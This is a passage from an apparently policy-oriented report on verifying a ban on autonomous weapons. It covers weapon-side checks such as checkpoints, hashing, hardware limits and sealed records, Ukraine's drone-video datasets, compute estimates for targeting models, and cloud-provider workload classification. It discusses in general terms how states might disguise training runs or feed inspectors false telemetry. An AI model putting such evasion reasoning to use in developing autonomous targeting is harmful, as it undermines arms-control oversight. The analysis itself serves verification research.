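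In his example, inspectors want to confirm that a military drone cannot use force without a human decision. The state opens the weapon-release subsystem to them and keeps the rest, such as fuel management, closed in quarantine zones. The inspectors look for AI inside the release subsystem and then trace the instructions that enter it. If any can come from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that an AI gives the order. If all of them come from open subsystems without AI and lead back to a human, the drone passes.

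The barrier between zones can be physical, with no wire connecting the secret targeting computer to the weapon. It can also be software that Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, which accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. A checkpoint could let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block a command to fire. Because all instructions go through the checkpoint and its code can be short, inspectors would have a realistic chance of understanding it.

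But a software update could rewrite the checkpoint. To detect this, Mittelsteadt suggests hashing, a calculation that turns any amount of code into a short string of characters. The same code always gives the same string, even a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work out the code from the string. Inspectors would store the string from their first visit and compare it with a new one later, without keeping a copy of the secret software.

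Inspectors would not have to visit every drone. If a state had secretly converted a tenth of a large fleet, a random check of 29 drones would find at least one converted drone about 95 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95. But the check only covers the day of the visit. If inspectors come once a month, a state can convert its drones with an update the day after they leave and use them for weeks before the next visit. Monthly checks would therefore not meet Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond effectively.

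Mittelsteadt proposes a device on the drone that would periodically hash its code and broadcast the result. That would shorten the wait, but the device has to read the code that is actually running. If the drone's own software supplies the code, altered software could supply the old version. His alternative is the sensor that reads the electronics' radiation. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar method detected malicious code more than 99 per cent of the time. For a fleet of drones, false alarms would matter just as much. If the sensor wrongly flagged one compliant drone in a thousand each day, a fleet of 10,000 would produce ten false alarms daily. Mittelsteadt lists ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming among the things that could alter the signal.

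A physical gap is sturdier, because no software update can add a wire, but it can still be bypassed. The drone must accept a firing command, normally over a radio link, and a computer on the ground could send that command in place of the operator. Harack and colleagues point out that this would at least keep the drone dependent on a connection, which limits its range and exposes it to jamming. Inspectors would have to extend the verification zone to the operator's console to close the loophole.

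Verification zones suit a drone that releases a missile better than one that carries its own warhead into the target. For the second kind, steering is a large part of the attack, so inspectors need to examine the navigation software, which is also what a state would most like to keep in quarantine. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide neatly and expects states to introduce the design gradually as they build new ones.

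### Hardware too weak for autonomy

A state could instead show that its drone lacks the equipment to operate without a human. Harack and colleagues suggest checking its processing power, memory, internal bandwidth and electric power. A drone without enough of any one of these cannot be fully autonomous, whatever software it runs.

An update cannot add memory to a drone, so this approach handles the basic problem better than a software inspection does. But updates can make software more efficient. Write *c* for the drone's computing capacity and *r* for the capacity that autonomous targeting requires. The drone is safe only while

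*c* < *r*,

and engineers keep reducing *r*. If autonomous targeting requires twice the drone's capacity when the agreement comes into force, one halving of *r* uses up the whole margin.

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors look for specialised AI chips, which requires less access than reading code. He recommends this only as a rough first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI and may be enough for small drones, the weapons that armies can most easily mass-produce.

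A state that accepted hardware too weak for autonomous attack might lose permitted functions as well. A drone with an operator may need a capable processor to navigate when the enemy jams its satellite signal, or to mark vehicles on the operator's screen. The state could also fit a better processor after the inspection, although that takes more work than a software update, and a captured drone or its wreckage might expose the change.

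### Proof that the approved model is the one installed

A third approach checks the AI model instead of the hardware, in two steps. The state shows that a model complies with the agreement, then proves that this model is the one in the drone. For the second step, the drone could display a fingerprint of the model it has loaded, or use a chip that runs only licensed models.

The least speculative version that Harack and colleagues describe takes place in a facility that both sides have inspected. Technicians load the approved model into the drone, the drone encrypts it with its own key, and the inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted version. The inspectors can later check any drone against that fingerprint, possibly even one recovered as wreckage, without being able to read the model. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware, and Harack and colleagues estimate, very roughly,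 that building it might take several years of focused effort.

This method is aimed at the software-update problem, but it also makes legitimate updates harder. A military that retrains its detector every fortnight would need to get 26 versions a year approved and install each one under supervision. A stricter design would permanently bind one model to one device and rule out updates, which would solve the verifier's problem but leave the weapon with outdated software.

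The inspectors might also be fingerprinting the wrong thing. Drones with and without an operator can run the same vehicle detector, so a fingerprint of the model's weights alone would match in both. The fingerprint would need to cover the code that decides where the detections go, so inspectors would again have to examine the parts of the weapon that Mittelsteadt was trying to isolate.

### Sealed records of use

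Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and would instead check each attack afterwards. In a later piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014), they write that it may be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons as such, but possible to verify that a human controlled each use of force.

Suppose a drone operator sees a truck on the screen and orders an attack. The console saves the video and other data the operator saw, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. It could also film the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record. A sealed recorder on the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this recorder a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone. It also sends the hash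 and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which records when the weapon fires.

Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about the attack. If somebody later alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself, the state hands over the record and the inspectors hash it again. The evidence supports the state if

hash(record produced) = hash(stored) and *t*(command) < *t*(firing).

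A record that someone wrote or edited after the attack would fail the first condition. A drone that fired without a command from an approved console would have no earlier hash to match.

Updates matter much less here, because the inspectors don't need to know what software the drone contains. If an update removes the approval step, the next attack will show up as a firing with no matching command. This works only if the glass box detects the firing independently of the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann also allow the weapon to supply the signal, which altered software could suppress.

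The main weakness is that the evidence comes after the attack. A state could prepare an autonomous mode in secret, keep perfect records for years, and switch the mode on in the first week of a major war, when it may no longer care about inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann recognised the risk of secret preparation. They thought weapons of strategic importance might need stronger measures, and they expected national technical means to remain important. Gubrud argues that the prospect of exposure should be enough to deter cheating, but this depends on how much a state fears the consequences once it is fighting.

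Genuine records can also show very little human judgement. An operator who approves every box within half a second would still produce a complete set of records. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the US directive on autonomy in weapons left it unclear whether an operator had to place a cursor over the target or could simply say "Go". Their own, much stricter standard requires the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on machine recognition, so a box drawn by the vehicle detector would not be sufficient grounds for an attack.

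Harack and colleagues think the logging scheme requires no speculative technology and expect it to need only minor changes to how data moves. They still consider proving compliant use the hardest kind of weapon verification. Somebody has to judge whether the recorded attack followed the rules, and human investigators would learn about the state's operations and equipment while doing so. Drones that operate alone for months might also lack the storage for a complete log.

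The wording of an agreement could also undercut the scheme. The Geneva expert group's draft text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Because this description is based on capability, a state could have flawless records of how its systems were used and still own weapons that fit the description. The wording is not final, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft from June 2026.

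A broader rule would avoid much of this. Gubrud and Altmann observe that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors can see that most of them have no room for a crew. But it would also outlaw the remotely piloted drones that many armies now depend on, so it is an unlikely compromise.

### Letting states check themselves

Governments have moved towards much softer arrangements. Harack and colleagues find that states generally build their own systems for following their own interpretation of the rules, and that other countries can see very little of how these systems work. Reviewers of their study told them the international discussion was heading towards measures and procedures that states adopt publicly.

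National weapon reviews are the established example of checking the weapon itself. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous drone, a ministry's lawyers and engineers might examine test results, decide where commanders may use it, and require a new review after a major software change. A government could publish the review procedure without the results.

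Reviews of this kind can handle updates well because the state's own engineers have full access to the code and can examine each new version before release, which a foreign inspector is unlikely to be able to do. But a rival has to trust the state's account of the review, and a government that intends to cheat can review the permitted version and deploy a different one.

Weapon reviews are also expensive. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the technical and financial demands give states a strong incentive to cooperate and share information. Shared test methods could help careful governments avoid mistakes, which is worthwhile even if the methods don't help catch dishonest governments.

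Gubrud and Altmann point out that some agreements work without any compliance measures. States have regularly respected the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers. A monitor run by non-governmental organisations does much of the checking for landmines and cluster munitions. These cases make self-restraint more plausible, but an army gives up less by forgoing blinding lasers than it might by forgoing drones that keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio links.

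### Where the two views part

The choice between monitoring infrastructure and checking weapons depends partly on how much computing power and data military AI needs. Monitors have something to look for if a useful targeting model requires thousands of chips and a steady supply of new video, but if a small team can adapt a public model on a few workstations, monitors will miss the easiest violations to commit.

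Even a large footprint helps only if verifiers can tell that it is military. They would have to use cloud records and outside sensors to distinguish the training of a vehicle detector from the civilian work around it, or at least to narrow the possibilities enough to justify an inspection.

Even if a cloud company holds the record a verifier wants, the law might also forbid the company to give it to a foreign government. Access to weapons is limited too, since checking one requires the owner's permission unless the verifier has captured it.

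Infrastructure monitoring could expose where a military keeps its computers and how heavily it uses them, while weapon checks could expose designs and combat records. A defence ministry would prefer to keep all of this secret, but may accept whichever method reveals less to its enemies.

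## How much data and computing a weapon's AI needs

The best public evidence on how much data and computing a weapon's AI needs comes from Ukraine, because its forces have stored drone video since 2022 and its officials have published figures on how much they have and what they do with it.

### Ukraine's drone video

Ukraine has at least two large collections of war data. OCHI, a non-profit system, began in 2022 as a way for commanders to see video from all nearby drone crews side by side on one screen. Its team started saving the video after realising it was a useful record of the war. Hunder (2024) reported for Reuters in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that OCHI took feeds from more than 15,000 crews and had collected 2 million hours of footage. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said that 5 or 6 terabytes arrived on an average day.

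The defence ministry's collection comes mostly from DELTA, a battle-management system that puts sightings from drones, satellites, ground cameras and soldiers on a shared digital map. An application called Vezha streams live drone video to DELTA's users, and the ministry's Avengers software searches the streams for enemy equipment. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates the flow of video, photographs, sound and text at tens of terabytes a day.

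According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, DELTA stored and processed all its data in the cloud, on servers in foreign countries, which protected it from Russian strikes. Ukraine's parliament had changed the law a week before the invasion to let government data move to the cloud, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An observer who searched Ukrainian territory for a large military archive could have missed DELTA's.

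### From footage to labelled frames

Avengers started as a volunteer project. In 2022 the team labelled footage from fixed cameras along major roads and trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in it. After the Russian army retreated from northern Ukraine and its vehicles stopped moving freely in most areas, the footage and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone video, where the same tank can appear at any angle, size or resolution.

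The ministry did not have enough staff to label all this, so volunteers and private companies helped. According to CSIS, they had written standards for handling differences in resolution, season and metadata. Developers can filter the resulting "universal military data set", for instance to get only footage from one kind of camera at one altitude. The team built a separate test set, in which a given tank might appear in several colours, in a bush or under an anti-drone net.

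Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones by August 2026, according to its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says that software trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. It gives this figure for recall but none for precision, so the software may also mark many things that are not targets. The ministry is recruiting companies to its platform, so it has a reason to publish the more flattering number.

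The ministry lists two common uses for models trained on the frames. In the first, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last stage of the flight. In the second, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The second drone is an autonomous weapon if that logic lets it attack without approval. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that the operator decides whether to engage. A verifier could not confirm this from the data, because models for both uses are trained on the same frames.

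### Britain's access

In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let allies train drone software on its battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Britain was the first foreign government to accept. On 24 August, Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed an AI partnership that covers access to Avengers AI Labs, the ministry's training platform. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026) says that thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply data to the platform. The leaders' *Joint Declaration of Intent* refers to "secure data and compute pathways" between the governments but creates no legal obligations.

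A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

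Developers send their training code to the platform and run it there, but they cannot copy the data, Myronenko told UNITED24 Media. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, writes instead that allies have "direct access" to more than 2 million hours of footage. The ministry is more likely to be right about its own platform, and the 2 million hours match the figure OCHI's founder gave in 2024.

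More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use Avengers Labs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a second platform, which Ukrainian agencies built with the American software company Palantir. Its users work mainly on interceptors that detect and destroy attack drones. The ministry says some interceptors already do this autonomously. An agreement that banned only weapons that target people would not cover them.

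Platforms like these could make a cooperative verifier's work much easier, because dozens of companies train their models in one place, where the operator can log each job and the footage it used. But Ukraine built the platforms to protect its data, and a foreign verifier would need its permission to see the logs. A verifier who monitored only data centres in Britain could also miss a targeting model that a British company trained on Ukraine's platform. The footage stays on the platform, but the trained weights, which fit on a memory card, have to be copied off it before the model can run on a drone.

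### Where other militaries keep their data

Russia has had more trouble storing its footage. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that Russia has no equivalent of DELTA yet and must develop its own cloud or get one from a partner. According to the article, Russia had relied heavily on Western servers, which made it harder to save video from every drone. Storage can therefore limit a country that cannot rent it, at least when that country wants to keep all its footage.

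NATO is building a classified cloud. UNITED24 Media describes a plan in which member states buy their own sensors and the alliance combines the data on a jointly funded system. A verifier would probably have to ask the alliance for any usage records. Israel has used a commercial provider for some of its intelligence. Its Unit 8200 kept intercepted phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, but phone calls are not the kind of data used to train a drone to recognise trucks.

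### A rack of disks

Even Ukraine's video archives take up little space. If OCHI compressed its 2 million hours to 2 megabits a second, the total would be

2,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabits ÷ 8 = 1.8 petabytes.

Dmitriev's figures suggest a higher rate. Two million hours over roughly 1,000 days of war is 2,000 hours a day. At 5.5 terabytes a day, that is 2.75 gigabytes per hour of video, or about 6 megabits a second, which would make the archive about 5.5 petabytes. The estimate is rough because OCHI was probably receiving more video per day in late 2024 than in 2022.

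Storing 5.5 petabytes takes 184 disks of 30 terabytes each, or 367 with a backup copy. A single tall rack can hold all 367, and at 10 watts each they draw less than 4 kilowatts, which an ordinary office can supply. The incoming video, at 5.5 terabytes a day, averages half a gigabit a second, which one commercial fibre line can carry. If DELTA takes in 30 terabytes a day and keeps all of it, it needs another rack or two each year.

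The labelled frames, which matter most, take up far less space. At half a megabyte each, 5 million frames occupy 2.5 terabytes and fit on one disk that could be carried in a coat pocket. Played at 30 frames a second, they would last about 46 hours. A monitor has the best chance of noticing the full archive, but most of that is reconnaissance video that isn't needed to train any model.

Labelling data depends more on people than on machines. If a person spends 30 seconds on each frame, 5 million frames take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 23 people. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, along with training the model, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part. Labelling leaves records such as contracts and payrolls, but annotators need only a laptop and can work from anywhere.

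Data collection is the only stage that is hard to miss. Euromaidan Press reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air gathering footage. Russia already knows about them without a verification regime, and Ukraine would fly them even if nobody trained a model on the video, so the flights are not evidence of training.

A less ambitious developer needs much less data than Ukraine has. The British Army, quoted in The Canary (2026), says that AI needs "thousands of images" before it can reliably identify objects on a battlefield. One person could label 5,000 images in about a week at the same speed. CSIS describes a Ukrainian company, ZIR, that trained its targeting software on open-source data. The software runs on a module the size of a bar of soap, recognises infantry, civilian cars and tanks, among other things, and can lock on to a target a kilometre away. Because ZIR used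 open-source data, a monitor looking for military datasets might find none.

Each round of retraining may also require very little new data. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone. Engineers then update the software on all the stations remotely.

### Days on a single chip

Training a recognition model is also a small job. Suppose it takes 10²⁰ operations and runs on one H100 chip at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The time is then

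10²⁰ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days.

The 10²⁰ figure is only illustrative, but published training times suggest a similarly modest amount of computing. Ultralytics makes YOLO, a widely used family of public object-detection models. Its *Model Training* estimates that the smallest current model takes about six minutes to train on 1,000 images, going through them 100 times, on one high-end workstation graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, Ukraine's 5 million frames would take 500 hours (about three weeks) on one card, or less than three days on eight.

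A larger model would take longer to train. According to the cloud company Spheron, the family ranges from 2.4 million to 55.7 million weights. If training time also grew in proportion to the weights, the largest version would need about 11,600 hours on one card, or a little over a week on 64 cards. Those 64 cards would fit in a server room and might draw 60 kilowatts with cooling, far less than the large data centres that remote monitoring can find most easily. Developers could further reduce the computing needed by making fewer passes through the data, because many frames from the same flight look almost alike.

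CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, which they can update quickly. The software also has to run on a cheap chip aboard a drone that may fly only once. For analysing drone footage, specialised models were more accurate than a single comprehensive one. Breaking Defense (2025), citing research by CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar, reports that most of the guidance software began as free open-source models, which developers then retrained on battle data.

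The military effect can still be large. CSIS reports that drones that can navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones that cannot. A change of that size across thousands of drones could well be militarily significant in Nitze's sense. It also counts against Fujimoto and Benz's hypothesis that compute tracks danger especially closely in military AI, at least for weapons of this kind.

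### Searching thousands of video feeds

Running the models may take more computing than training them. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point distinguishes AI that helps one drone crew search its own view from AI that works across many feeds, as Avengers does. The second kind has to process every connected feed for as long as that feed lasts.

If 1,000 drones send video at 30 frames a second and one graphics card can process 500 frames a second, the system needs 60 cards running continuously, or almost 44,000 card-hours a month. That is nearly four times the estimate for training the largest YOLO model on all 5 million frames. Computing demand matters in practice too, since CSIS reports that the team behind Vezha saves its more thorough analysis for difficult footage, such as video from high altitude.

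A monitor is more likely to notice a system that searches live video than a training run that ends after a week. Such a system may still be the wrong thing to look for, because it helps commanders find targets for artillery or for drones with human pilots, and an autonomous drone does not need it after launch.

### Commercial models adapted for war

Language models need far more computing. The largest ones require data centres that are easy to see, but companies build these models mainly for civilian customers. A military can then adapt a finished model.

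A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 500 years on one H100 at the speed assumed above. To adapt the model with 100 million tokens of military documents, roughly the length of 750 books, takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 29 hours of one chip's time. Engineers would spread the work over a few servers, because the model is too big for a single chip's memory. The military part of the work is 150,000 times smaller than the civilian part.

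Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that rules based on computing power miss military AI largely for this reason. They criticise a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a model of that size would take 30,000 H100s about three months and draw about 40 megawatts. It would require a million times more computation than training the illustrative vehicle detector. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that such thresholds do not cover narrow models built for particular military tasks, and that companies were already working with armed forces to adapt commercial models with military data.

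They would shift attention from computing to data, arguing that AI uses familiar chips and software and that training data sets a system apart. One option they raise is extending export controls to data for AI that supports surveillance and targeting. Their argument supports monitoring data, but they also identify a serious problem with such monitoring. Commercial models have already learned from large amounts of personal information, which can be useful for finding and tracking people. A military that uses such a model gets some of that benefit without collecting any data, so there may be no separate military dataset for a monitor to find.

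### Which weapons leave a large footprint

The estimates put most small drones at one end of the range and planning systems that use language models at the other.

| System | Data | Computing | Likely site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a target chosen by an operator | Thousands to millions of labelled frames | Minutes to weeks on a few graphics cards | Office or server room |
| Drone that searches an area and selects its own targets | Can be the same frames | About the same for the detector | Office or server room |
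| Software that searches live video from many drones | Millions of frames and a constant flow of new video | Dozens of cards running continuously | Server room or rented cloud |
| Planning or intelligence system built on a language model | Public text and images, then military documents | 10²⁴ operations or more at first, about 10²⁰ to adapt | Large civilian data centre, then military servers |

The drones in the first two rows matter most for an agreement on autonomous weapons, and they are the hardest to detect by monitoring infrastructure. The first stage of developing the planning systems in the last row is highly visible, but a verifier would see only a company training a general-purpose model. Finding out whether a military later adapted that model would take customer records or inspectors.

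Developing AI for larger weapons might leave more traces. To train AI for a long-range aircraft that combines radar, infrared and radio signals, a developer would need recordings from sensors that few civilians own, and could not easily replace them with pictures from social media. Collecting the recordings would take specialised aircraft and test flights, but the computers used for training might still fit in a server room.

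The data and computing needs of swarms, in which many drones coordinate with each other, are harder to estimate. CSIS found only small-scale swarming experiments in Ukraine in early 2025. By 2026, British, American and Australian drone swarms were exchanging data during a joint trial, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). If developers train a swarm by having it fight millions of simulated battles, it could need much more computing than a single drone's detector and hardly any battlefield footage. Monitors of computing power would then be more likely to notice the training than monitors of data.

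## What a cloud provider's records can show

A developer who rents computers to train a drone's detector, or to run a swarm through simulated battles, leaves records with the cloud provider. Providers keep these records to bill customers, maintain equipment, catch fraud and meet legal duties, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), in which Heim and colleagues examine how providers could help enforce rules on AI. The study covers computing rather than data, and focuses on companies training the largest general-purpose models.

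### What providers already record

The table lists the main kinds of record, what a verifier might infer from each, and an innocent activity that would produce much the same record.

| Record | What it might suggest | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details, internet addresses and login times | A defence ministry or weapons company is renting the machines | The same ministry's payroll |
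| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | The largest training run the customer could have carried out | Scientific simulations |
| Storage volume and its growth | A growing archive of drone video | A city's traffic cameras |
| Data moving in and out | Regular deliveries of footage, or the export of a finished model | Backups |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Training rather than the use of a finished model | Civilian training |
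| Activity of each chip and its memory | The type of model | A civilian model of the same type |

The provider's own count of chip-hours is more reliable than a customer's name or internet address, because a customer can give a false name or disguise its address but can hardly alter the count. Only some providers log each chip's activity. Providers don't normally inspect a customer's code or data, and they design their systems to prevent such inspection.

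Storage figures alone are of little use. An archive like OCHI's would grow by about 5.5 terabytes a day, but a city with 1,000 traffic cameras, each recording at 2 megabits a second, would add 21.6 terabytes. The addresses the video comes from would be more helpful, since traffic cameras do not upload from a front line. But an army might collect its footage at a headquarters before sending it on.

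A small training run would be even less conspicuous. The illustrative run of 10²⁰ operations takes one H100 about 69 hours, which costs less than $350 at $5 an hour, the rental price assumed in Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). Heim and Egan put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at $350 million or more. At the time, a customer who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so the provider's staff would know about a run of that size before it began but would have no reason to notice the smaller one.

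### How workload classification works

Workload classification means using measurements of the machines to infer what kind of computation they are running. The simplest version needs little more than the customer's order and the traffic log. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips with fast links between them, and little data enters or leaves the cluster during the run. A finished model that serves the public constantly sends answers to many addresses, and demand may drop at night. Heim and Egan list these signs among others. They add that Amazon and other providers already detect customers who mine cryptocurrency against the rules, which suggests that the general approach is practical.

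A system that searches live drone video would produce another pattern, in which video arrives from many sources at once and short lists of detections go out. But a security company that monitors shop cameras would produce the same pattern.

To make finer distinctions, researchers train a second AI model on examples. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues did this on a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They first ran 3,430 jobs of known types so that they could label each one correctly. During each job, the cluster logged seven measurements for every chip the job used, including power draw, temperature and how busy the chip was. One minute produced 540 readings of each measurement, or 3,780 numbers. The researchers condensed these into 28 numbers recording how much each measurement varied and how closely each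 pair of measurements moved together.

They then trained a random forest, a program that builds many chains of yes-or-no questions (for example, whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount) and takes a vote among them. On recordings held back from training, the best version picked the right neural network out of 26 in 93 per cent of cases. It did worse on the first minute of a job, probably because loading the data looks similar whatever the network. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised the accuracy to more than 95 per cent by summarising the whole job instead of one minute.

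The 95 per cent measures how well the program could tell one neural network from another. Later writers have overstated it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), for example, describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training. But all 3,430 jobs were neural networks, of ten types in 26 versions, with no weather simulations or other ordinary computing among them. The conditions were also cooperative, since the researchers ran the jobs themselves and did not try to disguise them. Many jobs used several chips, so the test had 19,481 recordings in all. Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided these into training and test sets without keeping each job's recordings together, which would have made the test easier.

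The result still has some relevance to weapons because about 86 per cent of the jobs were image networks, the broad family that includes vehicle detectors. A provider with a similar classifier might be able to tell that a customer was training an image model rather than a language model, but it would not learn what the images showed. Researchers originally designed U-Net, the most common network in the MIT data, for medical images.

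A provider would combine the classifier with other checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the provider first verify the customer's identity and ask what the chips are for. The classifier would then test the customer's answer, and staff would follow up when the result was uncertain.

### Newer tests from 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested whether AI training can be told apart from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, the use of finished models, scientific calculations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used nine routine readings that the chips report once a second, and collecting these does not slow the work down. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, catching 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagging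 3.06 per cent of other work. Accuracy fell as low as 43 per cent against the hardest disguises, which the classifier had not seen before.

These readings pass through software that the machine's owner controls. That is acceptable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company owns the machine. But a state that owns the machine could give an inspector false readings, unless the chip has hardware that prevents tampering.

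Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200, a newer relative of the H100, so that they did not have to rely on the owner's software. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, use of a finished model, and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They tested only one chip, and all the AI models were language models. The method also requires access to the building, because somebody has to attach a probe to every chip.

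Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, would instead detect training with one power meter for a whole facility. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle of work, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations with no concealment, the method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. It is designed for large groups of chips working in step. The power draw of thousands of other chips would probably hide a vehicle detector being trained on one card.

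None of these studies tried to distinguish military from civilian work, and such measurements probably could not do so. A given network performs the same multiplications whether its training images show tanks or delivery vans, so the chip draws almost the same power.

### Fifty military jobs in 100,000

Suppose that somebody nevertheless built a classifier for military work, and that it was right 95 per cent of the time about military and civilian jobs alike. A provider runs 100,000 jobs, of which 50 are military. The classifier flags about 48 of the 50. It also flags 5 per cent of the 99,950 civilian jobs, or about 5,000. The share of alarms that are real is

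(0.95 × 50) ÷ (0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 99,950) = 0.94 per cent.

Investigators would have to examine more than 100 alarms for each military job they found. Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern about civilian regulation in *Governing Through the Cloud*, warning that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high, given what could happen to a customer whom the provider wrongly reports.

A training detector would do worse at this task, because most AI training is civilian. If 20,000 of the 100,000 jobs were training runs, a detector with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would raise about 22,200 alarms. About 49 of them, or one in 450, would be for military jobs. Even a perfect detector would only improve this to one in 400.

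Other evidence can raise the share considerably. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the job is military ÷ chance of it if the job is civilian).

The odds that the job is military start at 1 to 1,999. An alarm from the 95 per cent classifier multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, to about 1 to 105. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 15 per cent, and a third would raise it to 77 per cent.

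Combining pieces of evidence works only if they are independent, and measurements of the same chip rarely are. A busy chip usually draws more power and runs hotter, so once a verifier knows the power draw, the temperature adds little information.

Knowing the customer's identity would probably help most. Suppose defence ministries and their known contractors run 2,000 of the jobs, including 40 of the 50 military ones. If the provider applies the 95 per cent classifier only to those 2,000, it gets 38 true alarms and 98 false ones, so 28 per cent of the alarms are real. But it misses the ten military jobs that other customers run.

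A verifier could also look for a pattern over time, such as a weekly delivery of video followed by a short training run. A contract with a labelling company would strengthen the suspicion that the work is military, as would a satellite image of drones on a test range. Civilian firms do some of these things too, but few would do all of them. A verifier who found them all would have shown that the work was military, but would still need to show that it broke an agreement.

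### Counting chip-hours without reading the content

Providers can measure how much computing a customer uses far more reliably than they can tell what it is for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, base a proposal for the United States on this. The provider takes the chip-hours from its bills and converts them into operations:

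operations = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

A thousand H100s, each running at 40 per cent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. The customer may have divided these among many jobs, so the total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run.

Under the scheme, the provider keeps a running total for each customer and issues warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. It cuts off any customer who reaches the threshold without having passed an identity check, which also covers the company's ultimate owners. The provider never needs to see the customer's code or data.

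Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to affect only the developers of the largest models, and later supported starting at 10²⁶ operations. A vehicle detector needs far fewer. They accept that some dangerous specialised models need little computing, but they think a threshold low enough to cover every model would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the industry.

Chip-hour counts would be better suited to a limit on a military's total computing, which is closer to what Fujimoto and Benz have in mind. If a ministry promised to use no more than a million H100-hours a year, and rented all its chips, the provider's bills could show whether the ministry had kept its promise, without revealing what it had trained. The bills would not cover chips that the ministry owned or that an undeclared contractor rented for it.

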